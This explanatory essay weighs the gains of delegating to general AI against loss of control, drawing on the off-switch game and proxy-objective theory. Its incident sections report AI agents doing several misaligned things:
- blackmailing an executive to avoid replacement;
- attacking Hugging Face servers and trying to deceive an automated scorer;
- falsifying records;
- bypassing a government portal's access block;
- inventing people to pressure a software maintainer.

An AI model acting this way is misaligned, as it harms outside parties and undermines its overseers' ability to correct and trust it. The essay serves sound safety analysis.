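# Can the gains from general AI in science, military tactics, management and economics be captured without losing control?

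## What is the trade-off?

General AI means an AI system that performs well across most kinds of intellectual work, unlike earlier systems that handled a single task such as playing chess or sorting mail. Such a system could speed up research, plan military operations, run parts of a company, and inform or make economic decisions. Its operator, the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for directing it, gains most when the system can act without waiting for permission, but this freedom also lets its mistakes take effect before anyone notices them. The operator therefore has to decide whether to deploy the system and how much to delegate to it.

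*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes a small version of this trade-off in a study of students who used an AI system for routine university chores. In one task the system searched a folder of mixed documents for a tuition deadline, and in another it drafted an email to a professor and sent it. If the deadline is wrong, the student can check the folder again, but nobody can recall the email, and it reflects on her. She could let the system draft emails and send them herself, which would prevent most embarrassments but use up some of the time she had hoped to save.

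*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) imagines general AI raising everyone on Earth to a living standard considered respectable in a rich country. World output would rise from $76 trillion to about $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today (674 divided by 0.05). If the technology arrives gradually over ten years, the value drops to $9.4 quadrillion, and over twenty years to $6.8 quadrillion, so slowing it down out of caution would lose some of the value even if the full gain eventually arrived. The estimate ignores political obstacles and assumes no revolutionary inventions. The gain comes from software and robots that apply existing knowledge at far greater scale, so most of it requires AI systems that act, both on computers and in physical settings such as farms and building sites.

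### The main terms

An agent is an AI system that acts by itself over many steps to reach a goal. For instance, it might compare flights, book a ticket and enter the trip in a calendar. Advisory AI answers, predicts or designs but leaves every action to people, so it would list the flights and the traveller would book one. The same model can serve in both roles. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which experts wrote with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, describes an agent as a model plus software that gives it tools such as a memory and a web browser.

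Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its operators intend. If a traveller asks an agent to "find the cheapest flight" and it books a 3 a.m. departure with two changes, it has followed her words but not her intention. As Bengio and colleagues point out, people also use "alignment" for a match with the intentions of developers or of society as a whole, so a system can suit its operator and still harm everyone else. Control is the operators' practical ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. The traveller has control as long as she can cancel the booking or block the card. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe, such as a spending limit on the card, human approval or outside audit.

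Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain control. Suppose a shop owner switches off the agent that orders her stock, but copies of it keep placing orders from computers nobody can trace. Loss of control can also happen gradually, through many separate decisions to delegate, without any system rebelling. Suppose a family firm lets software set its prices, then choose its suppliers, then screen its job applicants. Each step saves money, but after ten years nobody in the firm can do the work or tell whether the software does it well.

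Bengio and colleagues call these two forms active and passive loss of control, and they report some early evidence of habits that could contribute to the gradual, passive form. In one study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when the correction took extra effort. Both studies measured individual skill and diligence, and neither tested whether a society could become unable to take back decisions it had handed to AI.

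People disagree about how bad an event must be to count as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found that some require a system more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable one. Several treat the loss as irreversible, while others allow for recovery. They propose grading events by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Someone who calls the danger overstated may be thinking of strict loss of control, while the person they disagree with is describing the bounded kind.

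Experts disagree widely even about the severe outcomes. Some consider extinction plausible, according to Bengio and colleagues. Others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Wiener and Good

Mathematicians described the problem long before anyone could build general AI. Russell quotes Alan Turing telling an audience in Manchester in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

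Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worked out how this might happen in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began with a checkers program that reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each factor in a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had written it. Wiener then supposed that someone trained a similar machine for nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, which need rules that define victory. If those rules differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices the nation.

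The points in the war game are a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. A bad proxy does limited harm if somebody can step in, but Wiener worried more that nobody could. People correct a machine by watching what it does and responding, which fails when the machine finishes before they can respond or they learn the results too late. In his everyday example, the owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire when its action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene". Many safeguards exist to preserve the ability to intervene, but Wiener doubted that cleverer machines would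 make this easier. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote, and compared the machine to the learned Greek slave who ended up directing his Roman master.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, expected an explosive development in science once machines could design better machines, with medicine making giant strides every month. He also thought that such machines, if properly "motivated", could make useful political and economic suggestions. He wanted there eventually to be only one of them, under the United Nations, since several might come into conflict.

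Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, went further and opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Good added that it would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition matters because people would be taking the machine's own advice on how to control it, and they could trust that advice only if the machine were already docile.

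### What general AI can do in late 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Developers have since replaced those models. In November the newest included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The commentator Zvi, in *AI #195*, put the two level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, with Astra three points behind on the ranking published by the firm Artificial Analysis. Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October as the leader of a revised version of that ranking, though Zvi complained in *AI #192* that nobody could use the model yet. High scores do not guarantee a better tool.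 By early December Zvi, in *AI #197*, found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but a step back in many kinds of practical usefulness. These systems can also carry out long sequences of actions that nobody ordered. In July, two OpenAI models left a test environment and entered another company's servers, as Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) recounts. According to Linford's *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (2026), some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI systems, now favour a slower pace, and Anthropic has put off training its next model until January.

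### How much to delegate

Stix and colleagues divide an AI system's freedom to act into three parts that an operator can adjust: the setting in which it works, the resources it can reach, and the actions it has authority to take. An accounting agent, for example, may work for a tennis club or a power company, may or may not have internet access, and may be allowed to make payments or only to prepare them. They advise granting only the permissions the task needs and weighing the benefits of any wider permission against the loss of human oversight. Bengio and colleagues describe the same dilemma for governments, which may forfeit benefits by keeping AI out of critical systems but may raise the risk by letting it in broadly if the safeguards prove inadequate.

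*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a formal model of a worker who decides how much of a task to hand to an AI system and how carefully to check that the result is correct and is what was wanted. In one version, delegation is a number *d* between 0 (nothing) and 1 (everything), and the model subtracts a penalty δ*d*², which rises faster than *d*. For some workers, the best choice is then to delegate only part of the task.

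As a simple example with invented numbers, suppose that a level of delegation *d* brings a gain of 100*d* and a loss of δ*d*². The net result is 100*d* − δ*d*², which peaks at *d* = 100/(2δ) whenever that value is below 1.

- With δ = 120, full delegation yields −20 and no delegation yields 0, so an operator who sees only those two options leaves the system switched off. Delegating about 42 per cent of the work would have yielded about 21.
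- With δ = 80, full delegation yields 20, and the same operator hands over everything. Delegating 62.5 per cent would have yielded about 31.

Two features of the model may also explain why people delegate too much. Workers choose how to do a task based on their own estimate of how often the AI succeeds, but the quality of the result depends on the true rate. A shortage of time or attention can rule out both doing the work by hand and checking it thoroughly, which leaves delegation with little checking. However, the worked example is too optimistic in assuming that an operator who has set *d* too high can lower it later, since this is no longer possible after a loss of control.

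Delegating to AI can also change how the operator behaves. Infobae describes an experiment, published in *Nature* in 2025, in which people could hand a task to an AI system by giving it a general goal such as earning more money. The share who behaved honestly fell from 95 per cent to as low as 12 per cent. A vague instruction let people avoid asking outright for the dishonest act, so this kind of harm doesn't require a fault in the AI.

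One standard for when an operator may raise *d* is "justified delegation", proposed in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in digital and physical settings. It covers the largest class of tasks for which a system can demonstrate competence, stay within its authority, expose the outcomes and side effects of its actions, and return to a safe state when its assumptions fail. The survey offers this as a rule of thumb and does not claim that anyone has measured the limit.

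### Three features and four fields

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists the features of a task that should govern how much of it an operator hands over to AI. One is how hard and costly it is to check the result. Software can check a formal mathematical proof, so people can accept one from a system they do not trust, whereas open-ended research requires a trusted system or expensive review. Another is whether the effects can be undone. It is easy to reverse a draft email or a flag on a database entry, but not a sent email, a deleted database or a completed financial trade. The paper adds that for tasks with grave consequences, close monitoring may cost so much that employing a person would be cheaper.

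A third feature is an opponent who punishes delay. Wiener's factory owner suffers from slow information, but nobody exploits his delay. A commander or a trader faces someone who may gain from each second spent on approval, so a safeguard that would only slow other work can lose them the battle or the trade. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push operators towards weaker safeguards when good ones are slow or expensive to develop.

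The early texts touched on all four fields where these features vary most visibly. Good wrote about science and economic policy, and Wiener wrote about war and the factory. The ratings below are a hypothesis based only on the three features.

| Field | How fast can people check a result? | Can people undo an error? | Does an opponent punish delay? | Expected difficulty of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
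| Science | Quickly for proofs and code, slowly for experiments | Usually, while the work stays in the laboratory | Rarely, though a rival may publish first | Low |
| Military tactics | Slowly, often only after the fighting | Rarely | Usually, sometimes within seconds | High |
| Management | Over months, through imperfect figures | Often, at a price | Sometimes, over months | Medium |
| Economics | Quickly for prices, over years for policy | Seldom for trades, gradually for policy | Strongly in markets, weakly in government | Medium to high |

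Military tactics scores badly in every column, so it is probably the field where gains and control conflict most. The low rating for science holds only while checking keeps up with output. It does not apply to a laboratory that receives a thousand plausible results a week and can test only ten, or to one whose research could produce something dangerous outside its walls. The rating for management describes single decisions, most of which a firm can reverse. But slow feedback lets many of them accumulate before anyone sees the effect, as in the family firm above, so the danger is mainly gradual. Economics hardly fits in one row, because a trading agent competes with rivals in fractions of a second, while an agent that designs a tax has no such rival but may be wrong for years before the error shows in the data.

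## Why might an AI's goals diverge from its operators'?

Slow checking and irreversible actions do the most damage when an AI system pursues something its operator never intended. This can happen without malice or malfunction, because a system can do exactly what its target or training rewards and still work against its operator.

### Targets that leave something out

Wiener's war machine would have won on points and sacrificed the nation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out mathematically when a proxy objective does this kind of harm. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a target that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The robot improves its score on the target step by step, and nothing in the target keeps it from reducing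 the attributes that were left out.

One example is a website that ranks posts for its users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The site's value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the AI's target includes only revenue and engagement quality.

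Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system pushes up revenue and engagement, the total climbs until all four attributes stand at 5. That gives 20, the best total possible, and an operator who checked at this point would call the system a success. But the system's target is only revenue and engagement, which can still rise, so it carries on until they reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The total is then about 14, lower than at the start.

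Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also prove that any target that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and, for any level of utility, the feasible states worth at least that much must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, the second condition means that no attribute can become extreme without lowering total utility. In the website example, the omitted attribute can't fall below zero, so the loss stops at 14.

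The theorem assumes a fixed target and a robot that never stops optimising. If the operator can regularly replace the target after checking how the robot has allocated resources, she benefits in the model even under pessimistic assumptions about the robot's behaviour. The website's designer, for example, could add diversity to the target once she saw that diversity was falling. This remedy requires the operator to stay involved, which is partly what she wanted to avoid by delegating the work.

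A target can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives a little credit for a step towards the goal, as if that step were valuable in itself. Suppose a laboratory's agent earns 100 points for a discovery and, through a designer's mistake, 5 points for each day it spends acquiring equipment. If each discovery brings 50 days of routine work that earns nothing, the agent earns about 2 points a day from discoveries and 5 from acquiring equipment, so it gets the highest average score by never discovering anything. The laboratory is invented, but the ratio of one to twenty comes from the paper. There, the best policy under the mistaken reward stays at the intermediate step permanently and makes a loss in every period under the intended reward.

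### Training that rewards the score

Developers of general AI rarely write down a formula for the system to maximise. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader, which can be a program or another AI model, is also a proxy because it checks whether the work passes, not whether the model did it as intended. If a model copies an answer and the grader misses this, training makes the model more likely to copy again.

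Reward hacking occurs when an AI earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended. In a well-known early case, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more elaborate case. An agent that had to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. The agent had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was allowed. OpenAI found that such complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to one of its research models, and that training then reinforced it.

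An AI can do well on ordinary tasks even if its goals differ from its operators'. A model that has learned to do the work and one that has learned to get a high score will behave alike whenever honest work is the easiest way to score well. Their behavior differs when the task is too hard or the grader is weak, and by then the operator may already trust the system.

### Subgoals and the off-switch game

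An agent that has to book a flight needs a working payment card and internet access, and it needs to keep running until it has made the booking. Access, resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well may pursue them even if nobody has asked it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites Stephen Omohundro's version of this argument, which is that even a machine indifferent to its own survival must avoid being switched off if shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal.

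Some people argue that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that access and continued operation can become useful to a system even if neither is its final goal. But they argue that whether this happens depends on the system and its constraints, so it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power.

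Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised a small game to find out when an AI would not disable its off-switch. The AI is considering an action. It can act immediately, bypassing the person in charge, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it. The AI aims to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and that she knows which.

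- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because she stops the action whenever it is bad.

The AI does best by deferring. It needs no built-in obedience for this, since her decision gives it information that it lacks.

Human supervisors make mistakes. If a supervisor decides wrongly at a rate *e*, blocking some good actions and allowing some bad ones, deferring to her is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 6*e*, or 7 − 13*e*. Acting at once is worth 1, so deferring is better as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent.

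This tolerance depends on the AI's doubt. Suppose that the AI is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting at once is then worth 10, and so is deferring to a perfect supervisor, who can only confirm what the AI already believes. If she errs 1 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 9.9, and the AI does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result: an AI that is certain of what the person wants has reason to defer only if she is perfectly rational. The same action with different levels of confidence gives these figures:

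| AI's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

All these values rest on the AI's own beliefs, which may be wrong. An AI that is 99 per cent sure but badly mistaken will override a fairly careful supervisor when she is right to stop it. But deferring isn't always safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off-switch.

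The constant error rate above is a simplification. The original paper assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake and that the AI's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises both assumptions as unrealistic and solves the game for any pattern of belief and error. In this general solution, the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

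A more serious limit is that the AI in the game already wants what is good for the person. A system trained to get high scores may have no such aim, and it would then treat her refusal as an obstacle rather than as information. In a related case that the paper covers, the AI treats being switched off as a random event, like a lightning strike, and deferring never beats the better of its other two options. So the game gives designers something to aim for, an AI that is unsure of its goal and learns from correction, but no way to check whether a particular trained model is like that.

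### What agents have done

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested the subgoal of avoiding shutdown in a fictional company, using 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to the company's email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials. The scenario left few other ways to avoid replacement, and the models may have recognised it as a test. In a further analysis, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the trials where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

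In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them had set up a shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

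The agents apparently did this to pass the test. Before July, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among them. The agents soon worked out the flags by an illegitimate route, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject flags obtained this way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions, but it too describes agents that continued the attack for days after they had the right flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer in fact made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

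The agents' behaviour looks like reward-seeking that produced subgoals. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information for the group. Self-preservation explains less of the behaviour, since METR found agents volunteering for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

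One agent declined to join the attack because it was "clearly unethical". Another paused, reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation, but when a fellow agent posted "GO", it took this as authorisation. It had deferred, as the AI in the off-switch game should, but to another agent instead of a person.

METR's account also has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and because the transcripts were so long, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

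A second case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

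According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete the task. A mistake in the set-up had led some of them to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the challenge within its rules, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. But a seemingly impossible task can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to succeed within the rules. AISI also couldn't determine when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

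The Medicare case began with a task unrelated to hacking. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI's research team had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test of its capabilities. On 18 June 2026, the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal blocked the agent's access to some of the information. The agent got past the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and notified the Australian agency on 10 September. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its models "attempted to look up answers" and took actions the company had not intended.

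Moody (2026) recounts in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on their tasks. In May, some of them began making edits under the name of one of the wiki's administrators.

### What the incidents show

In his Hinton Lectures (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. He thinks the Hugging Face attack included most of the steps of an AI takeover but lacked two main escalations: the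 agents didn't come to see humans as obstacles, and they didn't aim to take over completely.

Christiano thinks there is a high risk of a takeover within three years. He would put the chance at something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and he hopes precautions will make it much lower. He presents these as subjective judgements, since there is no model or set of past cases to calculate them from. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is similarly alarmed. In her Planned Obsolescence post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. In a passage that Moody quotes, she writes that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, it feels more than halfway to a full takeover.

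But the two missing escalations matter a great deal, because an agent that wants to pass a test can stop once it has passed, while a takeover requires goals that extend far beyond the test. The July agents came somewhat closer to such goals when they gathered resources for a group and worked on problems other than their own. Nobody has shown that more capable models would fully develop them, and the incidents aren't enough to establish how likely that is.

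The critics attribute the same events to poor engineering. An essay in Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It points out that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets in a poorly secured environment, without the safeguards it uses in its products. The essay, written by people who made their careers in environmental debates and claim no special knowledge of AI, finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human qualities to software and obscures the real issues, though he admits that some of the agents' behaviour is hard to describe in any other way.

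OpenAI's findings partly support the critics. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI still calls the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training afterwards. The Medicare case is harder to explain as a hacking exercise that went too far, because the agent's task was ordinary research that an operator might well delegate. But it was still an internal test, so it doesn't contradict the essay's claim about released products.

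The disagreement about motive matters less than it seems, because if an agent breaks into a health portal, the breach is the same whether or not the agent had a real motive. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility. Both sides also accept that training rewarded cheating and that the agents carried the habit into new settings. The critics call this a fixable fault in the training, while Christiano doubts that anyone has a reliable fix yet.

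*Breakthrough Journal* also calls misalignment an incoherent concept, because people apply it both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks its instructions by hacking a website. This is a fair complaint about loose usage, but people can mostly resolve it by specifying whether a model is misaligned with the intentions of its operator, its developer or society.

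*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) is a more systematic review of 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control. It assessed whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would hold outside the laboratory. Overall, it rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. Strategic deception, reward hacking and self-preservation received the same rating. The evidence on whether AI systems can replicate themselves was mixed, and the evidence leaned against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use.

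The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the models behind the 2026 incidents. Those incidents provide some of the real-world evidence the studies lacked, since they affected companies, a government website and a volunteer's software project. But they had no control group, and investigators had to infer the agents' reasons afterwards. Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers can ever responsibly test the most dangerous properties under fully realistic conditions, so the evidence may stay patchy even if the danger is real.

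Researchers could still get better evidence on the causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases. It also suggests removing parts of that data to see how the behaviour changes. The critics' view that this is a fixable engineering problem would look much stronger if the cheating disappeared and did not return on new tasks, whereas a model that went on cheating in ways that were harder to detect would support Christiano.

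## Could AI that only advises deliver the gains?

Operators can't yet verify what goals a capable AI system is pursuing, but they can decide what it is allowed to do. Several researchers have proposed building intelligent systems with little or no autonomy.

### Oracles and tools

The strictest proposal is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. People decide what to do with the answers, so the oracle has no direct way to move money, run a laboratory or copy itself to another computer. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses ways of controlling an oracle and finds considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern lists some difficulties that Bostrom raised later. For example, an oracle might steer its users towards easy, useless questions or influence the world to make it easier to predict.

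In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) described a "tool AI" that advises people, which he distinguished from a dangerous mind trapped in a box. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was criticising an organisation that studied the risks of AI. A tool AI calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given its data, and then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. It has no aim that would be served by tricking the driver into taking that route.

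*Tools versus agents* illustrates the difference with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. It finds two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, and killing everyone scores very well if the target mentions only suffering. A tool would only summarise the plans, so a person could reject the first. The tool design therefore protects against a bad proxy objective, as long as somebody reads and understands the plans. But the tool and the agent differ only in this last step, and a programmer could turn the tool into an agent by changing it.

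In 2025, Yoshua Bengio proposed a more recent kind of oracle, Scientist AI, and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio wants to avoid training that rewards a model for imitating or pleasing people, which he considers a source of unintended goals. Researchers would use the answers in their own work. The system could also check AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. The agent would still take the actions that passed, so the limit has to be strict. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, a check that accepts this risk lets through about one harmful action a day.

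### Proposals that allow some action

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects general AI to consist of many separate services, which he calls comprehensive AI services. Each does a bounded task, such as translating a document, proposing a design or running experiments in a particular laboratory. Some are agents, but none has to pursue an open-ended goal in the world. People set the objectives, compare the proposals and monitor the results.

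Drexler tests the idea on cancer research. Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people as test subjects. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give the whole task to one system. Separate services could model cells, run experiments and write up findings, while people kept control of investment, experiments on living subjects and treatment, where law and ethics usually require human oversight. This removes the danger of a single agent that treats everything else as a means to a cure, but Drexler accepts that somebody could misuse the same services to help build such an agent.

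Drexler also doubts that oversight must slow research on AI itself. A person involved in every step causes delays, but someone outside the process can set the objectives and inspect the results without slowing it. He limits this claim to basic research on AI methods, because systems that act directly on the world raise different concerns.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes restricting AI systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. It would allow a self-driving car to act by itself because the car only drives, a personal assistant to handle many kinds of errand by itself if its abilities are modest, and a brilliant general adviser if it stays passive. Aguirre thinks humans are so effective because they combine all three properties, and that an AI system with all three could replace them entirely.

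Aguirre would begin with liability, which governments could tighten faster than they could set up a new regulatory system. Developers of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove them at fault. They could escape this strict liability with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is weak, narrow, passive or otherwise controllable. But he considers liability the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm to the public in the long run. He wants regulators to do that by licensing AI systems, with stricter requirements for more capable ones. As a backstop, he proposes limits on computing power, starting at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ operations per second when the system runs.

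These limits might not work for long. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI followed the same trend, the computation needed would fall by a factor of nearly 100 (2.5⁵) in five years. A developer could then stay under the cap with a system that would take almost 10²⁹ operations today. Aguirre also concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. So his rule is least secure for the brilliant adviser, the system that would preserve the most gains.

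### The chief executive and the adviser

An operator who accepts such restrictions might lose to one who doesn't. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argue that the disadvantage would be small. They assume that AI will far surpass people in many fields and that an AI capable of long-term strategy is possible. But they point out that to take over, such an AI would have to beat people who have powerful short-term AI, rather than people working alone.

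In this argument, short-term work is anything that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a choice of stocks for the next week. A short-term system may drive a car or execute a trade as well as give advice. A plan to raise a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has tried it.

Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to help less with long-term work because the world is chaotic. A sophisticated weather model beats a rule of thumb for the next few days, but its advantage shrinks in longer forecasts. They think the same applies to companies and countries, where the outcome depends on many people who are hard to predict. An AI would therefore have a large advantage over a human engineer but might have little or none over a human chief executive.

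They also think that training favours short tasks. If a system is rewarded only after a long series of steps, and any step can lead to a dead end, successful attempts may become too rare to learn from. With a 1 per cent chance of a dead end at each step, 37 per cent of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about 1 in 23,000 survive 1,000. Developers will therefore build many powerful systems by training them on short tasks, and Barak and Edelman see no reason why those systems should all develop long-term goals. Because training rewards each task separately, they call it unfounded to worry, for example, that an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future work would write a faulty one, accepting a low score now to collect high scores later.

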